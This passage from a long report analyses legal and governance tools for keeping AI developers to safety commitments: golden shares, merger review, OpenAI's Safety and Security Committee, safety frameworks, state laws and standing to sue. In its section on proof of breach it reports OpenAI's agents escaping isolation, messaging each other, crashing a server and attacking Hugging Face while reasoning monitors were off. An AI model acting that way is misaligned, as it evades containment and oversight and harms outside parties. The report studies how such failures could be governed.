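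A regulator could make the promise binding by turning it into a condition of approval. In 2023 the European Commission did this with Microsoft's offer to license Activision's games to rival streaming services. The commitment lasts ten years, and an independent trustee monitors it. For Hugging Face, a similar condition might guarantee access for competing chip makers. It would probably end after a fixed period and address only the harm to competition that the regulator had found.

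Huang, who made the promise, resigned in November 2026, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, pledged to "keep fighting for open-source AI". He will work for Nvidia if the sale closes, so his pledge will also depend on Nvidia. A golden share held by a private foundation would not depend on Nvidia in this way, but the companies have not announced anything like it.

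### Licensing the technology and hiring the staff

A buyer can get much of what it wants from a developer without buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, co-founders of Inflection AI, along with most of the staff of the company, which made the chatbot Pi. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models. Inflection remained a separate company with the same investors.

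A company that hires an AI developer's staff and takes a non-exclusive licence to its technology can avoid an American merger filing, because the filing rules cover purchases of shares and assets. Hiring people isn't a purchase of either, and a non-exclusive licence generally doesn't count as buying an asset. This arrangement can also avoid a stockholder vote and many private vetoes.

Regulators reached different conclusions about whether they could review the Inflection deal. The CMA decided in September 2024 that hiring the team and licensing the technology together amounted to a merger, because Microsoft had in substance taken over a business. It then cleared the deal, finding that Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. The European Commission also considered the deal a merger, but it fell below the revenue threshold. Seven member states had asked the Commission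 to review it but withdrew their requests after the court ruling that limited referrals. Germany's competition authority reached a similar conclusion and found that Inflection did too little business in Germany for it to intervene. The US Federal Trade Commission reportedly opened an inquiry into whether Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid a filing, but it is not known to have published a finding.

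The British decision makes it harder to argue that such deals are never mergers. But it would not have helped anyone worried about Inflection's mission, because the CMA considered only competition. Inflection was a public benefit corporation, and a buyer that hires a developer's staff doesn't have to adopt the public benefit stated in the developer's certificate of incorporation.

Nvidia later used the same method on a much larger scale. In December 2025 it agreed to license technology from the chip startup Groq and hire its engineers. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* puts the price at $20 billion. The Justice Department has examined that agreement too, according to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*. An agency can challenge a deal that harms competition even if the companies did not have to report it, but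 it may learn of the deal only after the engineers have moved. Even if the agency wins, a court can hardly order the engineers to return to their old employer.

### Golden shares held by states

Merger control and foreign investment review usually apply to a single transaction, while a state golden share gives the government a continuing veto over one company. Britain's government kept a golden share when it privatized the carmaker Jaguar in 1984. The share prevented anyone from acquiring more than 15% of the company until the end of 1990, but ministers gave up this protection early when Ford wanted to buy Jaguar in 1989. The government could choose not to use its power, as the OpenAI Foundation can with its Class N stock.

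The EU's highest court has struck down several European governments' golden shares, ruling that a state veto can discourage investors from other member states and so restrict the free movement of capital. In 2002 it struck down France's power to approve large shareholdings in the oil company Elf Aquitaine, because investors could not tell when the government would refuse. The following year it struck down Britain's golden share in the airport operator BAA. That share capped any holder's votes at 15% and required the government's consent to sell certain airports.

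Belgium won its case in 2002. Its energy minister could oppose only specific decisions about gas supply and pipelines, after the companies had made them and within a strict time limit. The minister had to justify any objection on energy security grounds, and a court could review it. These rulings don't bind the United States, and Britain has left the EU, but they show what a limited state veto looks like.

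Other governments use such shares to supervise technology companies. The Chinese state has reportedly taken small stakes in units of Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's parent, ByteDance (Fortune, 2025). In 2019, the Russian search company Yandex gave a golden share to a foundation that can temporarily replace the company's managers. Outside observers regard the foundation as a proxy for the government.

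### The American share in U.S. Steel

The US government obtained its golden share in U.S. Steel through the CFIUS review. The share lets the president appoint one director. It also requires written consent from him or someone he designates before U.S. Steel may, for example:

- change its name or move its headquarters;
- reduce the $11 billion of investment that Nippon promised;
- move production or jobs abroad;
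- buy a competing business in the United States;
- close or idle certain existing plants.

S&P Global (2025) reports that the certificate of incorporation bars certain people by name from acting as the president's designee, including the head of an investment firm that had campaigned to replace U.S. Steel's managers. In November 2025, Trump (2025) wrote to the company to name William Kimmitt, a Commerce Department official, as his designee and to appoint David Shapiro, another official there, as the government's director.

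It is unclear whether the government has ever used the veto. *Tools of Statecraft* says it did so in September 2025, to stop U.S. Steel from closing its steelworks in Granite City, Illinois. The company's chief executive denies this (CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*). In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick indicated that the government had not needed to use the share, although it had influenced the company "a little bit" (CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*). The disagreement may be partly about what counts as using the veto, because the security agreement separately bars the company from closing Granite City before June 2027, so officials could have objected without formally withholding consent.

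*Tools of Statecraft* defends the golden share as more flexible than a fixed list of prohibitions, because the company can try to persuade the government to allow a decision and the government can respond to unforeseen circumstances. It considers the share suitable only for moderately risky deals, since the government should prohibit a very dangerous deal outright and has no need to veto a harmless one.

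An American AI developer could probably avoid this route by selling to an American buyer, because CFIUS would have nothing to approve. Even with a foreign buyer, the companies could refuse the government's terms and abandon the deal. If a developer wasn't selling to a foreign buyer, the government would need its agreement or a new law to obtain a golden share.

### Proposals for public stakes in AI developers

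In 2026 American politicians and AI executives proposed public ownership of AI companies on a much larger scale. The Trump administration already held stakes in about 20 private companies, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cited in Fortune (2026). The new proposals involve ordinary equity, which has economic value and usually carries votes, though critics sometimes call them golden shares.

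A government with 5% of an AI developer's votes can't block a merger unless its shares also carry a special consent right. OpenAI suggested giving the US government 5% of its equity and wanted other leading American developers to do the same. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reports that the shares would go into a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays dividends to residents. The stake would be worth about $43 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion. The talks were at an early stage, and the plan might need an act of Congress.

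Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June that would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax, giving the government a stake that could block a sale. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* says that a seven-member commission would use the voting shares to "block decisions that hurt the American people". The bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, according to Roll Call (2026).

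Half the votes would normally be enough to defeat a merger, but the effect would depend on each company's structure. Half of Anthropic's Class A stock would carry only about a quarter of the votes on general matters, because the founders' Class F share has 50.1% of those votes. At OpenAI, the Foundation would still appoint the directors through its Class N stock. The bill would have to override those arrangements to give the commission a reliable veto at both companies. In an article about his plan, Sanders also called for equal government representation on each board.

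Sanders argues that AI companies built their products on humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share the profits and be able to slow the technology down. His proposed commission could block a sale on the grounds that the sale would make AI more dangerous, which no existing merger test clearly allows. But the president would nominate its members and the Senate would have to confirm them, so the commission's attitude to safety could change with elections.

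R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that governments that own shares in companies put politics ahead of commercial and technical judgement. In 2015 France spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake in the carmaker Renault from 15% to almost 20%, which helped it block a plan to give every share one vote. R Street fears that officials with similar influence over an AI developer would shape what its models tell people. The Renault case is good evidence that a minority stake can give a government real power, but weaker evidence against a share whose powers are limited to a few decisions, such as a change of control, because France used general voting rights that covered almost anything.

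A financial stake could also weaken the government as a regulator. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would have a vested interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake, say reports*. With a 5% stake, the government would lose more than $4 billion if a delay cut OpenAI's value by a tenth. An analyst quoted by Business Standard expects other countries to demand their own stakes in return for market access.

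A golden share without economic rights would avoid that financial conflict. Limits like Belgium's, with a list of decisions the government can veto, published reasons and court review, would also address some of R Street's concerns about political interference. The U.S. Steel share has a list of decisions that need approval, but its known terms don't require the president to explain a refusal.

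## How does a veto protect a safety commitment rather than money?

Neither merger control nor foreign investment review obliges a developer to keep its safety promises, so most of the protection for those promises has to come from the developer's own documents and from AI safety laws. A veto can help by stopping a sale to an owner who would abandon the promises, or it can apply directly to a safety decision, such as whether to release a model. Lawyers have much less experience with this second kind of veto, and money, the usual legal remedy, works badly for it.

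### Why a fair price cannot replace a promise

When a charity sells an asset, the main danger is that it gets too little. Suppose the Tern Foundation, the invented charity with a golden share in Tern Systems, sells its ordinary shares for $30 million when they are worth $40 million. An appraiser can calculate the $10 million shortfall, and a court can order the people responsible to pay it. That payment leaves the foundation as well off as a fair price would have. Paragraph 22 of the California Attorney General's memorandum takes the same approach to OpenAI's recapitalization, which had to be "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit.

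Suppose Tern has promised not to release an AI model until it has tested whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, and then releases it untested. No appraiser can value that promise, because nobody buys or sells promises like it. If nobody misuses the model, the foundation can't show a court any loss. If somebody does, paying the foundation doesn't help the victims, who are strangers to it.

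The threat of a lawsuit may not be enough either. Suppose the tests would delay the release and cost Tern $20 million in profit, while skipping them would create a one in 1,000 chance of $50 billion in damage. That is an average harm of $50 million, so Tern ought to wait. But Tern is worth only $4 billion. Even if a court took everything it had, its average bill would be $4 million, so its stockholders would do better to skip the tests. The foundation could prevent this with a right to halt the release, because it could use that right before anyone knew whether the damage would occur.

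Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, argues in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025) that companies have often escaped the full cost of dangerous products such as tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded gasoline. He says stockholders frequently kept profits from companies that never fully compensated society. He would at first hold companies liable for harm caused by their AI even if nobody could prove carelessness, and would make individual investors pay if the company couldn't. That would change Tern's calculation, but it would also be a radical departure from limited liability. Compensation would still come only after the harm, when it could do little for people who had died.

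### What counts as a breach, and who can prove it

The parties to a merger sign a contract and file papers with the state, so it is usually clear that a sale has happened. A broken safety commitment can be harder to notice, because the failure may be an engineer not running a test or a manager misjudging a warning.

The events before the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 are an example. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages on an internal board since May 12, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched the server and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7, and the attack followed within days. OpenAI has acknowledged that its systems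 for monitoring its models' written reasoning did not run on those evaluations.

It is hard to say which of these decisions, if any, broke a commitment. OpenAI had not released the models, sold anything or changed its mission. Employees made judgements that turned out badly, and they may have believed that the risk was small. To show that OpenAI had put profit ahead of safety, an outsider would need to know who made each decision, what they knew and why they made it.

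OpenAI holds nearly all of that evidence. Much of the public account comes from its own technical report and an investigation by two research organizations to which it gave access. An attorney general can issue a subpoena, but the California Department of Justice complains that OpenAI's responses to its subpoenas contained little that was not already public. Employees are another source, and the department's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) invites anyone with information about such incidents to come forward.

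Proof is only useful if a court can still act on it. A judge could order a developer to postpone a release until it completed a specified test. After the release, the judge could order the developer to withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that thousands of people have already downloaded. Courts can also enforce a precise promise, such as "complete these four tests before release", much more easily than a general one, such as "take safety seriously".

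### The rule that directors consider only the mission

OpenAI has two mechanisms that apply directly to safety decisions. Paragraph 8 of the memorandum describes a provision in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation that requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests or "any other interest". It also covers everything members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) do in that role.

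Suppose a new model would earn OpenAI Group $2 billion in its first three months but might help criminals break into hospitals' computers. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation would weigh the $2 billion against the danger, but OpenAI Group's directors have to ignore the money. They may still consider the harm that delay would do to humanity, for example if the same model would help hospitals find and repair their security flaws. So the rule doesn't always favour caution, but it removes the most obvious reason to rush the release.

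A rule that governs directors' reasons rather than their decisions is difficult to enforce. A director who wants the revenue can usually find a mission-based argument for release. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have already published one, writing that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", according to the Los Angeles Times. They may well be right, and may sincerely believe it. But anyone who accepts that argument has a mission-based reason to release almost any model, and a judge would struggle to tell a sincere director from one who was thinking about revenue.

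The rule's scope is also unclear because OpenAI has not said publicly what it counts as a "safety and security" issue. The term presumably covers a decision to release a model, but OpenAI could treat a training method that makes a model cheaper and harder to monitor as an engineering choice. In its November 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover other conflicts between money and the mission, such as lobbying against regulation.

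The rule binds directors, but employees make most safety decisions. OpenAI Group's board is not known to have considered whether to stop the evaluation in June 2026. If it never did, the directors could have followed the rule without affecting what happened.

The Foundation's veto over changes to the mission covers amendments to Article III of the certificate. The memorandum does not say whether the rule is in that article, so OpenAI Group might be able to weaken it without triggering the veto. If the rule is elsewhere, the Foundation would have to argue that the change disproportionately harmed its rights as the Class N holder. California must get 21 days' notice of four kinds of change, and this is not one of them. Deleting the rule would contradict a representation the attorney general relied on, which would give him grounds to sue, but he might find out only after the amendment had taken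 effect.

### The Safety and Security Committee's powers

The SSC is the stronger of the two devices. The memorandum requires it to be a committee of the Foundation, not of OpenAI Group. Paragraph 9 gives it "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security, through a contract between the two organizations. Paragraph 11 confirms that it can require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems".

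A committee that is too divided or overworked to act holds up a release if OpenAI Group needs its approval, but lets the release go ahead if the committee has to order a halt. The memorandum says that the approval right is "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, which leaves open whether the committee must approve every release or only the ones that somebody brings to it.

The SSC can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. If OpenAI weakens its safety framework, the committee doesn't have to accept the new thresholds. It can also act before a release, since its oversight covers development as well as deployment. It therefore appears to have had authority to demand changes to the testing that led to the Hugging Face attack, if it knew about the problems.

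Paragraph 10 is meant to keep the chair informed. He may attend all meetings of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, and he receives everything the board receives, including any additional material on safety and security. But these rights cover only what reaches the board, and an incident that employees consider minor may never get that far.

The Foundation's board could presumably change the committee's powers, which it defined in a written consent dated September 15, 2024 that OpenAI has not published. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general in advance of any material change, but he can't refuse it, and the memorandum sets no minimum notice period. He also can't refuse a material amendment to the contract that contains the approval right, and OpenAI only has to give him that amendment "promptly", which could mean after the parties have signed it.

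Suppose the committee halts a profitable model and Altman thinks it is being unreasonable. The nine directors who sit on both boards could vote to narrow the committee's authority, notify the attorney general, and release the model soon afterwards. They would have to justify this under their duty to the mission, and the attorney general could sue them if they couldn't. But the memorandum doesn't give the committee a vote on its own powers. If OpenAI Group ignored the halt, the same nine directors would control whether the Foundation enforced the contract.

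The memorandum requires only the chair to stay off OpenAI Group's board, so directors with duties to both organizations can fill all the other seats. The OpenAI Foundation improved the SSC in this respect by appointing Paul Christiano, who is not a director of OpenAI Group. He also knows the subject, which makes it harder for managers to reassure him with a vague answer.

The Foundation, however, holds a warrant that pays out only if OpenAI Group's share price rises sharply. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed, which could bias the SSC's decisions about releases. Under the mission-only rule, committee members must disregard that money, but they know it would pay for the Foundation's charitable work.

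Strine recommends a board committee similar to the SSC for companies that depend on AI. He thinks it should specialize in the risks created by the company's main business, since an audit committee is too busy with financial reporting. He also warns that independent directors are tempted to see their role as minor and let the chief executive direct them. He says directors should see for themselves how the technology works and keep asking questions until they understand the answers. A part-time committee would need staff to do that at a developer running hundreds of experimental agents at once.

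### Did the committee use its powers in 2026?

The best evidence comes from Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, who testified on May 12, 2026, in the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said that besides making the two formal requests to delay a model, the committee had often asked for more information before its final review, and that this had also caused delays. He did not identify the models or give dates, so some or all of this may have happened before 2026.

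In September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the most prominent halt of the year, but the decision is not publicly linked to the SSC. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users what it had done. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. Neither report mentions the SSC. Beaumont also reports that, the week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models until it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

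These decisions suggest that OpenAI's managers will sometimes give up revenue for safety without a public order from the committee. They may have acted partly because they knew the committee could stop them, in which case the veto worked without anyone using it. Or they may have acted for their own reasons, including bad publicity after the Hugging Face attack, while the committee did little. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right. This matters because managers who halt a release on their own authority can also lift the halt themselves.

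### Not For Private Gain's September 2026 assessment

Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI against all 20 commitments in its agreements with the attorneys general. It rated five as compliant and eight as "presumed compliant", which generally meant it had found no sign of a breach. It rated three as potentially noncompliant and one as partially compliant, and could not yet judge the other three.

The power to halt releases was among the five commitments rated compliant, based on Kolter's testimony. The mission-only rule was among the three that OpenAI had potentially broken. The rule exists on paper, but Not For Private Gain argued that the year's incidents, especially the Hugging Face attack, raised doubts about whether OpenAI Group gave safety enough priority in practice. It also argued that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable, because OpenAI had resumed testing despite seeing several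 warnings.

This is strong evidence of poor safety practice but weaker evidence that anyone broke the rule, because a director or employee can misjudge a danger without thinking about money. To prove a breach, Not For Private Gain would need to know what the directors discussed, and it acknowledges that much of the relevant information is not public. It does not know whether the SSC heard about the earlier failures to contain OpenAI's agents or took part in the decisions that led to the attack. OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident.

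The assessment therefore mainly recommends disclosure. It calls for OpenAI's first annual report on its mission to define "safety and security", explain when the SSC has used its authority, and describe how the committee learns about incidents. It also raises the questions of whether the SSC had any say in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon and whether its contractual rights would survive a stock market listing. The requests are reasonable, and OpenAI could meet most of them without revealing anything useful to a competitor or a hacker.

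OpenAI does not appear to have published a point-by-point reply, but its response to the incident gives some idea of its position. In August it promised new safeguards and an updated safety framework, and Not For Private Gain credits it with recognizing the problem.

### How a safety framework weakens without triggering a veto

A safety framework turns a general promise into specific thresholds and actions. OpenAI first published its own, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. An April 2025 revision allowed OpenAI to relax some requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. None of the Foundation's six consent rights mentions the framework. The SSC's approval right over actions "relating to safety and security" may cover changes to it, but the memorandum doesn't say so, and OpenAI has not published the contract that might specify this.

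A company doesn't have to rewrite a framework to weaken it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework and identifies these differences:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
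|---|---|---|
| A model with critical capabilities | OpenAI stops developing it further | No matching commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties to test models and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Judging risks and safeguards | An internal Safety Advisory Group is responsible | No matching commitment |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |

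The older framework is still in effect, so OpenAI can say it has withdrawn nothing. But breaking the newer one can lead to penalties in California, and the two differ most on subjects that mattered in 2026, such as unreleased models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on models that OpenAI had not released.

Inaction can have the same effect. The Preparedness Framework did not specify safeguards for models with critical capabilities, but OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached that level. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model called Astra had reached the critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find new weaknesses in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, with little human direction. OpenAI had still not added the safeguards to the framework, which it had last revised almost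 17 months earlier. It had also promised to review the framework at least once a year.

OpenAI did pause many of Astra's training and testing jobs until it could move them to more secure systems, and it added encryption and monitoring. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI improvised these measures when it needed them instead of following standards it had set in advance. A company that writes the standard after building the model can choose one that the model already meets. A right to veto changes to the framework would not have helped here, because OpenAI had not changed it.

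Companies can also reinterpret their commitments. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had omitted safeguards that its framework required at that level, and had therefore violated California law. OpenAI disputed this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. That may have been the original intention, but OpenAI was deciding for itself what the promise meant, and the stricter reading would have required it to delay its product.

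In September, the Midas Project made another complaint, saying that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of its models, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

Even changes to a mission statement can be hard to trace. The *OpenAI Report Card* says that OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety from its nonprofit mission as part of the restructuring, while Not For Private Gain finds no public change to the mission since the restructuring. Both could be right if the wording changed before or during the restructuring, or if they rely on different documents. In October 2025, the Delaware Department of Justice described the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI.

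A veto would handle these problems better if it applied to releases instead of amendments. Suppose Tern's certificate bars Tern from releasing a model unless the Tern Foundation has confirmed in writing that the model passed the tests in the 2026 framework. If Tern forgets to update the framework, the old tests still apply. If Tern reads a test more generously than the foundation does, the foundation's reading determines whether Tern can release the model. If the foundation doesn't respond, Tern has to wait. The disadvantage is that tests go out of date quickly, so Tern would also need the foundation's help to replace a useless test with a better one.

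### Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic openly changed its main commitment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had included a pledge to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. A rewrite that took effect in February 2026 dropped that pledge. Anthropic would now consider holding back only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

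The Long-Term Benefit Trust could object to the change but could not veto it. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer proposed amendments, and the board approved them after consulting the trust. The trustees also had indirect influence through the directors they had elected, who included Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings at the time. As with a merger, the trust could have blocked the change only with enough votes on the board.

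The case for the rewrite is that one company's pause may not make the world safer. If Anthropic stopped while its competitors continued, less careful developers might build the most powerful models, and Anthropic would have less influence over regulation and safety research. An honest statement of what the company would do might also have been better than a pledge it no longer believed in.

Critics can reply that a promise to pause matters only when a developer has something to lose by pausing, which is when competitors are close behind. The new condition releases Anthropic from the promise in that situation. If every developer adopts the same condition, none will pause in a close race, even if all of them would prefer to. OpenAI's allowance for competitors with weaker safeguards has the same problem.

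The disagreement is mainly about whether competitors would respond to a pause by slowing down or by catching up. Outside trustees without shares in the company would have had no financial reason to prefer either answer, though they would not necessarily have judged the question better than Anthropic's board. If they had held a veto, Anthropic would have had to persuade them before making the change. Its policy at the time only required it to consult them.

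In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI whether it still stands by this promise and how it would carry it out. But nobody outside OpenAI has a clear power to decide that a rival has come close enough.

### What state laws require when a framework changes

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

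He can't refuse the change, and he may not see the reasons for it until after the model is released. If a developer dropped a test on March 1 and released a model on March 2, it could wait until March 31 to explain why. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, so the explanation has to be honest, but it would be enough to say truthfully that the test was slowing the company down.

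SB 53 may encourage developers to promise less. A company that commits to ten tests and completes nine has broken its framework and may be fined, while one that commits to five and completes them all has complied. OpenAI's decision to write a narrower document for legal purposes fits this incentive, though the company may also have wanted to keep its legal duties separate from ambitions it expected to revise. The maximum penalty is $1 million, and OpenAI is valued at $852 billion. A developer in a close race might choose to pay the penalty rather than keep a promise, though the total could be much higher if a court found many violations.

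New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has rules similar to SB 53's on publishing a framework and explaining material changes, and it also requires large developers to register with the state. Neither law requires an official to approve a new framework. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its framework, which would help with the problem of proof, but can't veto a weaker framework.

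These laws make it harder for a company to drop a commitment quietly, as xAI did with its benefit corporation status. Employees, customers and investors can read the reasons and object. A state that wanted to protect the commitment itself could require notice before a change rather than after it, or keep the old framework in force for models already in development. It could also require an official's approval, as California does when a nonprofit hospital is sold, but the official would need enough technical staff to judge whether a new test was better than the old one.

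After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to propose adding independent audits and shutdown controls to SB 53, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. The *Report Card* also notes that the company's own reforms remain voluntary.

### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord covers some of the same subjects as the state laws, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company that weakened its framework after signing would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure.

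The accord has already had some effect. In November OpenAI signed agreements letting four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI saying this work supports its commitments under the accord. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the arrangement as a pilot.

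The pilot may also be an example of a promise becoming narrower. On September 12 Altman pledged to match Anthropic's offer to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI's assessors receive some of the resources that its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. Mowshowitz, writing as TheZvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI cited the accord but not the pledge. He hopes that the pilot will lead to fuller access, and it is too early to rule that out.

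The assessors have some independence. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports, on questions such as whether OpenAI would detect a model that was secretly working against it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm. The announced terms don't let any of the four organizations delay a release, so an assessor that found a serious danger would have to persuade OpenAI's managers or the SSC to act.

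## Who can go to court when a veto or a promise is ignored?

An outside assessor can only try to persuade OpenAI's managers, but a veto holder can go to court to force them to act if it has standing, sues in time and asks for something the court can still order. Standing depends on whether the company violated the plaintiff's rights, so concern about the outcome isn't enough.

| Who sues | What they must show | What a court can order |
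|---|---|---|
| Veto holder | The company took, or is about to take, a step that needed the holder's consent | Stop or undo the step; damages are usually small |
| Dissenting director | A dispute over board seats, access to records or the validity of a corporate act | A ruling on that dispute |
| Attorney general | A charity's directors are breaching their duties, or the charity broke an agreement with the state | Stop or undo the step, remove directors, or return money to the charity |
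| Donor | The gift created a charitable trust or came with conditions the donor can enforce | Enforce the terms; any money normally goes to the charity |
| Stockholder | The company violated the stockholder's own rights, or its directors breached their duties | Stop or undo the deal, or award damages |
| Employee | The employer broke the employee's contract or punished a protected report | Lost pay, or an order to end the retaliation |
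| Member of the public | An injury of their own that the law recognizes | Compensation or protection for that person |

### Veto holders and directors

The veto holder has the simplest case because it is enforcing its own right. The Tern Foundation, for example, would need to show the judge the certificate of incorporation and the merger agreement, and the two sides would argue about whether the veto clause covered the merger. The foundation would not have to prove that the merger was bad for the mission.

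A body that appoints directors can also go to court. Section 225 of Delaware's corporation law lets any stockholder or director ask the Court of Chancery to decide who validly holds a board seat, and the court handles these cases quickly. If Anthropic refused to seat a director chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the trust could sue as the holder of the Class T stock.

The OpenAI Foundation's board decides whether the foundation sues, and nine of its eleven directors also serve OpenAI Group. If those nine did nothing, one of the other two, Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano, might want to sue alone, but directors have little basis for doing so under Delaware law. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a director who owned no stock could not sue on the company's behalf.

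California's more generous nonprofit law lets a single director sue over a breach of charitable trust, and in 2023 the state's Supreme Court allowed a director to continue her case after she lost her seat. But the legislature wrote that law for nonprofits formed in California. The OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware corporation, so Kolter and Christiano could not count on it. They could more safely use their right to see the Foundation's records and take what they found to an attorney general.

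### Attorneys general, donors, employees and the public

An attorney general can sue without owning stock or having suffered a loss. The California and Delaware offices can sue the Foundation's directors for breaching their duties to the charity, and the California office can also enforce its memorandum in the San Francisco court.

Neither office has that power over Anthropic, which is not a charity. An attorney general could use other laws, such as those against misleading the public, but those laws don't protect the trust's powers. Delaware's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the certificate of a corporation that abuses its powers, but this would end the company, so it is poorly suited to preserving a developer's mission.

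Donors usually lose control of a gift once they make it. In 1997 the Connecticut Supreme Court refused to let the Herzog Foundation sue the University of Bridgeport, which had closed the nursing programme that the foundation's scholarships supported. The foundation had not reserved a right to enforce the gift's terms, so only the attorney general could sue. A donor who wants to protect a developer's mission should therefore reserve that right in the gift agreement.

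Employees have no general right to enforce a company's mission, even if they took the job because of it. California's SB 53 lets certain employees sue over retaliation for reporting catastrophic risks, but it doesn't let them block a sale. Employees who own stock may also sue as stockholders. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic employees who join a competitor lose their Class E voting stock. Their Class A shares would still give them standing as stockholders.

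Members of the public face the highest barrier. Federal courts require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury of their own, and being part of "all of humanity" is not enough. In California, members of the public can ask the attorney general for permission to sue on behalf of a charity, but he can refuse. They can also ask to file a brief in someone else's case, as twelve former OpenAI employees did in 2025 to support Musk's lawsuit.

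### The stockholder suit under Delaware's PBC law

Under the Delaware Code, stockholders who sue a PBC's directors for neglecting their balancing duty must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Practical Law's *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* (2020) explains that this threshold applies whether stockholders sue for themselves or on the company's behalf. Ordinary Delaware corporations have no statutory minimum for suits on the company's behalf, as Open Casebook points out.

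At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Anthropic expected at its listing, a 2% stake would be worth $30 billion. The alternative threshold of $2 million is about 0.00013% of the company, so listing made the required stake 15,000 times smaller. A wealthy individual can now bring this suit, which only the largest holders could have brought before the listing.

Suppose Anthropic's shares trade at $500. An investor with 4,000 shares has $2 million of stock, just enough to sue. If news of a safety failure cuts the price to $475, those shares are worth $1.9 million, and the investor needs another 211 shares or a co-plaintiff who owns them. A hundred people with $20,000 of stock each could also sue together at either price. Only holdings on the filing date count, so a later fall in the share price would not end the case.

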